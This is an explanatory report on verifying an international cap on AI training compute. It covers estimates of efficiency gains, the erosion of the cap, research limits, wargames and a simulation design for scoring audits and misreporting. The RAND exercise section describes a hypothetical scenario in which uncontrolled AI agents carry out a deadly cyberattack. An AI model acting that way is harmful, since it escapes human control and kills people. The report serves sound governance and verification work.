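The best-known estimate, a factor of 3 per year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which studied models from 2012 to 2023. The paper starts from a scaling law that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and the amount of training data, then adds a term for time, so that each year of progress acts like extra parameters and data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, citing a 2024 study.

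A newer estimate is a factor of 6. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 38 tests into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They related the score to training compute with the formula:

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average from comparisons of different-sized models that Meta had trained in the same way. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Training efficiency therefore improved by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

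The result depends heavily on k, and the estimates of k come from only three families of four models each. A lower k means that compute contributes less to capability, so better methods must explain more of the observed progress. One family gave a k of 0.12 and a yearly gain of about 20×, while another gave 0.20 and about 4×. With statistical uncertainty included, the gain ranges from 1× (no gain) to 50×.

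MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures. It is a quick analysis by Aaron Scher, who also co-wrote the treaty draft. For each of several scores on a benchmark index, Scher found the models that had reached it with the least training compute to date, and fitted a line to estimate how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median was a factor of 16 per year, and an average that gave more weight to the scores he trusted most was about 60. After considering other evidence, he expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would fall between 2 and 200.

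Some of Scher's individual lines are implausible, with one implying a 30,000-fold yearly gain and another only a 2-fold gain. A critic in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* called the method unreliable for this reason. But the same critic still expected catching up to be much faster than a factor of 3 a year, forecasting that the compute needed to match one recent DeepSeek model would fall by a factor of about 13 in a year, with an 80% range of roughly 4 to 63.

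Epoch AI's later newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares these studies and gives its author's best guess as a factor of 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes three lower estimates, all between 3 and 4, one of them a guess by Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
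| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | the most capable models, with some post-training | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | catching up with earlier models, 2023 to 2025 | 16 or 60 | 2 to 200 (for the forecast of 20) |
| Epoch AI | a best guess for all training | 10 | 2 to 50 |

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher measured how quickly developers catch up with an ability that someone has already demonstrated. Catching up is easier than doing something no model has done before, because developers can imitate the earlier model, train on its outputs, or benefit from knowing that the goal is achievable. The catch-up rate matters for a treaty because it affects how soon someone could rebuild one of today's strongest models under the cap. The rate of progress at the frontier also matters,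 because it affects how soon someone could build a model more dangerous than any that exists.

Distillation exaggerates gains in training efficiency because researchers usually don't count the compute used to train the teacher model. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. A treaty that follows the European Commission's rule and leaves out the teacher's training would undercount compute in the same way, so its cap would weaken faster.

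The studies also cover different periods and stages of training. The factor of 3 leaves out post-training, which has since become much more important. Developers may also tune newer models to do well on the tests researchers use to compare them, which would make progress look faster than it is.

Some methods may also save more compute on larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Over about a decade, all the improvements the study examined together made large runs roughly 3,360 times as efficient, which is a factor of a little over 2 a year. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the combined improvement might be only a factor of 20.

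If this is right, developers achieved some of the measured progress by using more compute with methods they already had. A cap would stop that source of progress, and efficiency would then improve more slowly than in the past. But the study ran its experiments at 10¹⁸ FLOP or less and extrapolated to 10²³. Better data, which Epoch AI believes explains much of the recent progress, may be useful without larger runs. It would be risky to assume, when setting a cap, that efficiency gains will slow down by themselves.

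Ho and colleagues also roughly estimate how much a compute limit alone could slow progress. On their scale, the most capable models improved by 0.55 points a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They estimate that if training compute were held constant, better methods would still add about 0.3 points a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. On the central figures, freezing training compute would have slowed progress by a little under half.

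### What this does to the cap

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the cap that holds back the same capability after t years is:

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

C₀ is the initial cap. The table applies this to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP per 90 days. The last two columns assume 40% utilisation in 16-bit format.

| Yearly gain (g) | Cap after one year (FLOP) | Cap after two years (FLOP) | H100-equivalents that reach the two-year cap in 90 days | Time until 16 H100-equivalents can reach the cap in 90 days |
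|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 36 | 2.7 years |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² | 9 | 1.7 years |
| 10 | 10²³ | 10²² | 3 | 1.3 years |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10²² | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 1 | 1.1 years |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | less than 1 | 9 months |

If training became six times more efficient each year, nine chips could break the cap after two years. They would draw about as much power as a few homes, and the MIRI draft would not require their owner to declare them. Scher and colleagues warn that if this trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they consider monitoring them undesirable even if it were possible.

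Leaving the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP would avoid this but let capability rise. After two years of efficiency gains at the same rate, a run at the cap would achieve what takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, almost as much as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. If efficiency rose 16-fold each year, a run at the cap would match one that uses 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP today.

The power figures for undeclared sites are calculated for H100s. Newer chips do the same work with less electricity and heat, so the smallest detectable site would hold more computing power each year, even if the cap stayed the same. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into faster or more efficient AI chips.

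### Is FLOP the wrong measure?

MIRI cites a 2024 critique by the AI researcher Sara Hooker for each weakness of FLOP thresholds that it concedes. A treaty can largely settle how to count FLOPs, but even with perfect metering, compute would still be only loosely linked to capability, and the effects of post-training and inference would still be uncertain.

Two models trained with the same total compute can differ greatly in capability. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, which is several years older, but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A treaty that limited only total compute would treat the two models alike.

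Extra inference can also improve a model's results without more training. A reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, which takes more computation for each question, but this extra computation would not count towards a training cap. A participant in the discussion of Scher's analysis noted that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 on the benchmark index with reasoning and 41 without. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models matched the test results of models with about ten times their training compute.

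Unlike training, inference requires new computation for every question. If each answer takes ten times as much computation, the same chips can produce only a tenth as many answers. A limited number of chips therefore restricts how widely anyone can use this method. This matters less to someone who needs to solve one difficult problem, such as finding a better training algorithm.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the number is only a first filter, used to pick out the few training runs that deserve attention. Testers then judge the models themselves. This is a good argument for a reporting threshold like the one in the AI Act, where the developer of a harmless model that crosses the line has to do some paperwork. It is a weaker argument for a cap, which bans all runs above it, whether harmless or dangerous.

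The MIRI draft combines the two by requiring inspection of training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and providing for tests of the resulting models. These tests could reveal that a model is more capable than expected from its training compute. The filter still becomes less accurate as training methods improve. If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, a run just below 10²² FLOP, which nobody would have to report, would match one of today's 10²⁴ FLOP runs after about two years and seven months.

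### Restricting research as well

Scher and colleagues would try to slow the efficiency gains themselves. Article VIII of their draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much more efficient to train, as well as research into methods for training outside monitored sites. The treaty's technical body would classify restricted research as either controlled, which governments would monitor, or prohibited. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

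The approved list of techniques for runs above 10²² FLOP would help enforce these limits. The draft's definition of methods covers choosing and generating training data as well as algorithms, which matters if better data drives much of the progress. An inspector who found an unlisted technique in the training code would have evidence of forbidden research.

The restrictions would help even if they only partly succeeded. If they reduced the yearly efficiency gain from 6× to 1.5×, the cap would have to fall only to 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP after two years, instead of 2.8 × 10²². Reaching the higher cap in 90 days would take 144 H100-equivalents instead of nine. That is still too few for satellites to find, but far more than the 16 that the draft exempts.

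Research is harder to monitor than chips because it leaves nothing physical to count. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers, checks on where researchers work, and auditors inside some organisations. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred people may be critical to progress. Tracking a group that small is feasible, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Compute limits alone would not stop this research, since Barnett found that even strict limits would have allowed about half of the innovations he studied.

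A single discovery could also undo years of gradual control, and the monitoring body might have little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. After another discovery of that size, about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP could do what 10²⁴ does now, and 45 chips could perform that in 90 days.

The research restrictions would prevent useful discoveries along with dangerous ones and require governments to watch people who had done nothing wrong. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep a compute limit effective. The figures support their reasoning, since a cap that has to fall by a factor of 6 each year soon becomes too low for anyone to monitor.

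### Revising the cap

Research restrictions are unlikely to stop progress completely, so the parties also need a way to change the cap. Under Article III of the draft, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, may immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of cluster that states must declare, and the limits on research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council acts by consensus, so either the United States or China could bring back the old cap by withholding approval.

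A veto might come even sooner, because another clause lets any Council member veto the technical body's decisions and doesn't exempt emergency ones. The draft doesn't say whether the Director-General could renew a lapsed change.

An emergency change to a rolling cap should last at least as long as the cap's window. Here the change lapses after 30 days, but the cap covers use over 90 days. Suppose a company used 8 × 10²³ FLOP in a short burst ten days before the Director-General cut the cap from 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²³. The company would be over the new cap without having done anything wrong, and the burst would count towards its total for another 80 days. If the treaty only barred it from further training in the meantime, it could wait for the emergency change to lapse on day 30 and then use the 2 × 10²³ FLOP left under the old cap.

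The Director-General would also need evidence that something had changed. Ho and colleagues tested whether their capability scores could be used to detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. In simulations with moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the speed of progress within two to three months. It also reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations where there was none. They recommend using it only to prompt further investigation. The method would also miss secret models, because it relies on published test results.

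Routine revisions could mean constant negotiation. To keep the cap at no more than twice its intended level, the parties would have to halve it every 7.6 months if training efficiency improves 3-fold a year, every 4.6 months if it improves 6-fold, and every three months if it improves 16-fold. Each revision would reopen the argument over which efficiency estimate to believe. A state that benefits from a high cap could refuse any change, since the existing cap stays in force until both sides accept a new one.

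The treaty could reverse that default by making the cap fall on a fixed schedule unless the parties agree to stop it. Companies could then plan ahead, and a refusal to negotiate would no longer keep the cap high. But negotiators would have to choose the rate in advance. If they assumed that training efficiency tripled each year and it actually rose 16-fold, the cap would be 28 times too high after two years. If they assumed 16-fold and it only tripled, the cap would be too low by the same factor and would prohibit a lot of harmless work.

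A slow automatic reduction with emergency cuts would limit both errors. The schedule could follow the lowest credible estimate, which would give neither side much reason to contest it. The technical body could then ask for larger cuts when its tests showed faster progress. Even if training efficiency only tripled each year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to 10²² in a little over four years. Three or four H100s, which together cost roughly $100,000 to $125,000 in 2025, could then use the whole allowance in 90 days.

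## Building a simulation of the treaty and scoring it

A treaty on compute needs a cap, a reporting interval, an alarm level and an audit schedule, and a change to one can undermine another. Drafters can test these rules in three ways before anyone signs the treaty. A software simulation applies the rules to invented usage records thousands of times and counts the failures. A role-playing exercise shows how people respond to an ambiguous reading. A technical trial runs the measuring instruments on real chips to find out how accurate they are. Without results from the exercise and the trial, the simulation's author would have to guess how large the instruments' errors are and how governments would respond.

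### Role-played exercises

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about a race to build advanced AI. Two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI technologies, without knowing what the others have chosen. A team can also keep its choices secret afterwards. A facilitator decides the results, using running scores for each team's soft power, hard power, cyber power and budget.

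*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Cooperation was hard and usually happened only when a government imposed it. Even when players had agreed to slow down, they struggled to ensure trust, and deception was common. Teams frequently stole each other's models or algorithmic secrets.

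These findings are a good reason to include false declarations in a simulation, but they don't show how often real states would cheat. The three facilitators had helped create the game and co-wrote the study, and they used their judgement to decide the outcomes of most of the players' actions. They completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players came from groups already interested in AI risk, and the rules allowed secrecy from the start.

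RAND ran a shorter exercise four times in 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the two-hour sessions, in which 11 to 14 officials, former officials and analysts played senior US national security advisers. In the first turn, they had to respond to a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack.

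The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war, but wanted to work with China quickly if an AI agent was responsible. Since they could not do both, they asked for faster ways to identify an attacker and a response plan written before any crisis. A compute treaty has a similar problem, because governments can do little with an alarm that doesn't identify the operator.

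Neither exercise tested a compute meter. Intelligence Rising has no running score for compute, and RAND's players received intelligence reports about an attack rather than readings of compute use. In a role-play for a compute treaty, officials could receive an estimate that the total is between 4 and 11, when the cap is 10, and decide whether to stop the chips. Four sessions would reveal arguments and misunderstandings, but would be too few to estimate reliably how often groups make a given choice. Even if all four groups ordered a stop, the share of such groups that would do so could be as low as about half.

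### Technical trials

Nuclear arms control offers the best precedent for a technical trial. In 1976 a disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design a seismic network to help verify a ban on all nuclear tests. In the group's early trials in 1978, analysts read seismograms by eye and sent the results by telex (Console 2025, *The GSE Story*). Three global tests followed, in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995 to 2000. Governments concluded the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, during the third test.

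The 1991 test ran for 42 days with 60 stations in 34 countries. According to a progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), about 20% of the 65,000 signal detections missed the deadline, and the data centres received more than 3,000 duplicate messages. Centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington each analysed the data, but all four reported only about 40% of the events on the final list. None of these problems involved cheating, and the United States and China might also disagree without either cheating if each calculated compute totals from the same logs.

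The third test used a single data centre. NORSAR's *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), a review by a Norwegian seismological institute, reports that in regions with enough stations, the network detected events about as well as theory predicted. Coverage elsewhere was too uneven to confirm the predictions. Recruiting countries also took much longer than expected. The plan called for about 50 main stations and 100 to 150 auxiliary ones, and in the second year 43 main and 87 auxiliary stations were supplying data, according to a later report to the Conference on Disarmament.

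These tests relied mainly on natural earthquakes, which nobody was trying to disguise. A trial of a compute meter also needs a team that tries to defeat it. *flop around and find out llm training workload size* describes a small experiment of this kind on two NVIDIA V100s, chips several generations older than today's. The experimenter recorded power draw, memory activity and traffic between the chips during 88 sample training workloads, then calibrated the meter on two thirds of the workloads and tested it on the rest, repeating this for 200 random splits.

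The best version had a median error of 10.4%. If the errors follow a bell curve, σ is about 15%, the same as the European Commission's tolerance under the earlier assumption. The experimenter then designed workloads to mislead the meter. The most effective ones raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst case the meter read 41% too low. A simulation should treat deliberate disguise as a steady under-reading, because widening the bell curve would produce as many high readings as low ones. These figures are only a starting point, since they come from two old chips and one person both ran the meter and tried to fool it.

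Larger trials are still at the planning stage. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes plans to demonstrate network taps and secure verification clusters on a small scale, using parts already on sale.

Daley proposes joint testing, like that done by the Group of Scientific Experts, before governments settle into negotiating positions. The group's work took two decades, so he wants short test cycles that could begin as separate national or unofficial exercises. The testers would agree in advance which kinds of cheating to try and have others replicate the results. They would publish the uncertainty ranges but keep the most sensitive evasion methods secret.

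### The nearest published model

There appears to be no published simulation of a cap on total training FLOP. The closest is a model of a pause in AI development by Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*. A leading country and a follower agree to stop improving their models, but either could continue in secret. Monitoring uncovers a secret programme at random, on average m times a month. If the other country has w months in which it can still respond effectively, the chance of finding out in time is:

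1 − e^(−mw)

At the start of the pause, a cheating follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of detection in that time is enough to deter a follower that weighs the odds, because it would lose so much if caught. A follower that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of succeeding.

Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme would advance faster the later it began. After two years, the leader has 5.7 months to respond, and deterrence requires more monitoring. From month 18.9, the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day.

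This sensitivity to cost is more informative than the dates, because Gan assumed the values that countries place on each outcome. The model also has no false alarms or missing readings, so drafters couldn't use it to choose an alarm level. The design below combines published parts: logs of chip-hours, the bell-curve error model, random re-runs of declared work, and the response steps in the MIRI draft.

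### The software version, step by step

1. The program creates companies and clusters, and gives each cluster a number of chips, a top speed and a responsible state. Some clusters can be undeclared.
2. A job generator fills each cluster's schedule with training, inference and idle time, using published runs as a guide to their size.
3. For each site and each 30-day step, the program adds up the training that counts toward the cap. This is the true use, which the simulated inspectors never see.
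4. It converts true use into reported use by applying the share that the company declares and the meter's error. Some readings arrive late, twice or not at all.
5. It adds the last three readings to get the 90-day total.
6. It chooses sites at random for an audit and determines whether the inspectors find any misreporting.
7. It raises an alarm if the 90-day total exceeds the alarm level or a site fails an audit.
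8. After a set delay, the program applies the response, such as a second measurement or an order to stop the job.

In outline, the program is:

```
repeat for each trial:
    create companies, clusters and jobs
    for each 30-day step t:
        for each declared site i:
            true[i,t] = counted training FLOP
            reading[i,t] = true[i,t] * declared_share[i] * (1 + error)
            if the reading is missing:
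                reading[i,t] = value from the fill rule
            total = reading[i,t] + reading[i,t-1] + reading[i,t-2]
            if total > alarm_level or audit(i,t) fails:
                schedule a response at t + delay
        carry out any responses now due
    compare true use with alarms and record the scores
average the scores over all trials
```

For each act of misreporting, the simulation only has to include its category (an understated amount, a false label, a withheld reading or undeclared hardware) and how much training it hides, not the steps for carrying it out. The simulated cheater should be able to switch categories when the rules change. Otherwise a new rule would look effective just because the cheater kept using the method it blocks.

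| Parameter | Value in the examples below | Source of a better value |
|---|---|---|
| Window | three steps of 30 days | treaty text |
| Cap | 10 units of 10²³ FLOP | treaty text |
| Most that site C can perform in one step | 7 units | chip register and fastest number format |
| Share of true use that the company declares | 100% if honest, 75% at site B | none, so test a range |
| Meter error | none at first | technical trials |
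| Missing readings | one in 18 | trial operation |
| Chance of an audit per site per step | none at first, then 10% to 100% | inspection budget |
| Chance that an audit finds misreporting | 80% | trials with known cheating |
| Alarm level | any total above 10 | negotiation |
| Response delay | none to two steps | treaty text and role-play |
| Undeclared chips | none | chip registers and intelligence, with a wide range |

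### Three sites over six months

The cap is again 10 units, or 10²⁴ FLOP, per 90 days. The example has three sites, each owned by a different company, and counts use from the day the treaty begins. For now, the meter has no random error and there are no audits.

| Site and quantity | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: true and reported use | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
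| A: 90-day total | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| B: true use | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B: reported use | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B: true 90-day total | 4 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| B: total on the meter | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| C: reported use | 2 | 2 | 2 | missing | 2 | 2 |
| C: total, gap filled with last value | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C: total, gap filled with full capacity | 2 | 4 | 6 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

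Site A reaches the cap in month 5 but never exceeds it. Site B exceeds the cap from month 3 onward, but its metered total never rises above 9. The meter shows 9 for both sites in months 3 and 4, so any alarm level low enough to flag B would also flag A. Only separate evidence, such as an audit, can distinguish them.

Site C's result depends on how the monitoring body fills in the missing month. Repeating the last value gives a total of 6 and no alarm. Assuming the site ran at full capacity gives 11 and an alarm that lasts three months, because the missing month stays in the window that long. The alarm is false if C used 2 units that month, but correct if it used 7, in which case repeating the last value would have hidden a breach.

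### Missing, late and duplicate readings

Repeating the last value gives a dishonest company a reason to lose its readings in the months when it trains most. At site C, one lost reading could hide 5 units, half the cap. Treating a missing reading as full capacity removes this incentive but punishes honest companies for faulty equipment.

If one reading in five went missing, close to the share of late detections in the 1991 seismic test, 49% of C's 90-day windows would contain at least one gap. Under the full-capacity rule, C would then be in alarm about half the time. The third seismic test had a reliability target of 99%. If only 1% of readings were missing, the share of windows with a gap would fall to 3%, so a strict rule is practical only if the reporting system is very reliable. NORSAR recommends duplicating all key equipment at the data centre and storing backup copies at national centres.

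The monitoring body could also calculate the lowest and highest possible totals. For site C, these are 4 (if it did nothing in the missing month) and 11. If both totals are below the cap, no action is needed, and if both are above it, the company has breached the cap. If the cap lies between them, as it does here, the company would have a few days to supply other evidence.

Suppose site C has 228 H100s. They can perform 7 units in a month running 8-bit training at 60% utilisation, but only 2.3 running 16-bit training at 40%. If inspectors can confirm from backup logs or a saved segment that the chips did the slower 16-bit work, C's highest possible total falls to 6.3 and the alarm ends.

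Late readings should replace the filled value as soon as they arrive. The simulation has to keep the totals from before and after the correction, because officials can respond only to the one they had at the time. Duplicates need a check too. If the monitoring body counted one of site A's 3-unit months twice, its total would rise from 9 to 12 and set off a false alarm. Unique entry numbers, as in the chip logs, would prevent this.

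### Scores

NORSAR found that a test's evaluation has to be planned before anyone builds the system, and that the evaluators should understand the system but not operate it. Anyone building a simulation should likewise publish the scoring measures before running it, or they could later choose measures that favour their design.

| Score | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| False alarms | alarms per honest site per year |
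| Detection probability | share of real violations that monitoring finds |
| Timely detection | share of violations that the response stops before the training run finishes |
| Inspection cost | number of audits, inspector-days and chip-hours for re-runs |
| Information disclosed | number of segments opened, and what a rival could infer from all the data |
| Harmless work blocked | permitted FLOP that companies lose to false alarms or safety margins |

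Site C is an example of how to calculate the last score. If the site used 2 units in the missing month and the false alarm stops its chips throughout month 5, it loses 2 units of permitted training. Its total then falls to 9, so it can resume training in month 6.

Information disclosure is the hardest part to score. If we count opened files, a trivial setting counts as much as a new training method. Daley would instead test what leaks when someone makes repeated queries and combines the answers with other data. The people running a simulation could give its reports to a separate team and measure how accurately that team predicts when a company's next large run will begin.

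Adding the scores together would require someone to decide how many false alarms are worth one detected run. That is a political choice, so the results should show each score separately.

### How one parameter changes the scores

Suppose site B is training a model that needs 20 units, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 4 units a month, it finishes after five months. Each month, every site has the same chance of an audit, in which inspectors re-run 32 segments of declared inference. If 5% of the hours B declares as inference are really training, an audit of B finds at least one false segment about 80% of the time.

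Audits take place at the end of a month, so only those in months 1 to 4 can stop the run. If a is the monthly chance of an audit, the chance of finding the misreporting in time is:

1 − (1 − 0.8a)⁴

The table also assumes that one honest segment in 1,000 fails because of a rounding error or faulty hardware.

| Monthly chance of an audit | Chance of finding B in time | Expected audits in six months, all sites | Segments opened | False findings at A and C |
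|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 1.8 | 58 | 0.04 |
| 25% | 59% | 4.5 | 144 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 87% | 9 | 288 | 0.19 |
| 100% | over 99% | 18 | 576 | 0.38 |

Raising the chance of an audit from 10% to 25% takes fewer than three extra audits and more than doubles the chance of finding B in time. Raising the chance of an audit from 50% to 100% takes nine more audits and adds only about 13 percentage points to the chance of finding B in time. An audit can also expose B's false reports in month 1 or 2, before the company has exceeded the cap.

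Audits help less when the response is slow. With a 50% monthly chance of an audit, inspectors have an 87% chance of stopping B's run before it finishes if they can act immediately. That chance falls to 78% if the response takes a month and 64% if it takes two. Drafters could therefore gain more from a faster dispute procedure than from additional audits.

This example can be solved with a formula, so it is a useful test of the software. The program should reproduce the formula's answer of 87% before anyone relies on it for more complicated cases. With 1,000 trials, random variation would typically shift the simulated figure by about one percentage point. More trials reduce this variation but don't correct a wrong assumption about the meter or the cheater.

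Koopmanschap and Barten suggest another useful result, the enforcement breaking point, which is the FLOP threshold at which a policy stops being effective. A simulation can find it by lowering the cap until a score becomes unacceptable. Suppose the parties want each audit to have at least a 50% chance of finding misreporting. As the cap falls, a company can break it with less hidden training. If the false share of B's inference hours falls in proportion, the chance that an audit of 32 segments finds misreporting drops to 50% at a cap of 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

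If training became six times more efficient each year and the parties lowered the cap to match, the cap would reach the breaking point in less than six months. With 100 segments per audit, it would be 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, but companies would have to open three times as many segments.

### What a simulation cannot establish

A simulation can show what follows if a state cheats in a given way, but not whether the state will cheat. In Gan's model, even when monitoring is good enough to support cooperation, a race in which both countries break the agreement remains a stable outcome, and the model doesn't predict whether cooperation or a race would occur. Role-play is also weak evidence of whether states would cheat, because the players don't bear the consequences of losing a real race.

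Whoever runs the program has to guess what share of cheaters would use undeclared hardware, and running more trials can't show whether the guess is right. The 87% chance of finding B in time assumes that the cheating takes place at a declared site, where inspectors can audit it. If half of all cheaters used undeclared chips that nobody found, the chance of catching a cheater in time would fall to about 44%.

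Good scores also don't create political will. Daley argues that monitoring is attractive when both countries expect development to continue and neither expects a small lead to last. A country that believes it can gain a lasting advantage has less reason to accept even accurate inspections. Trials could at most weaken false claims that monitoring is impossible.

Finally, the program's author chose the 10-unit limit. The program cannot show how much training compute a dangerous capability requires, so site A could pass every check and still produce a dangerous model within that limit.
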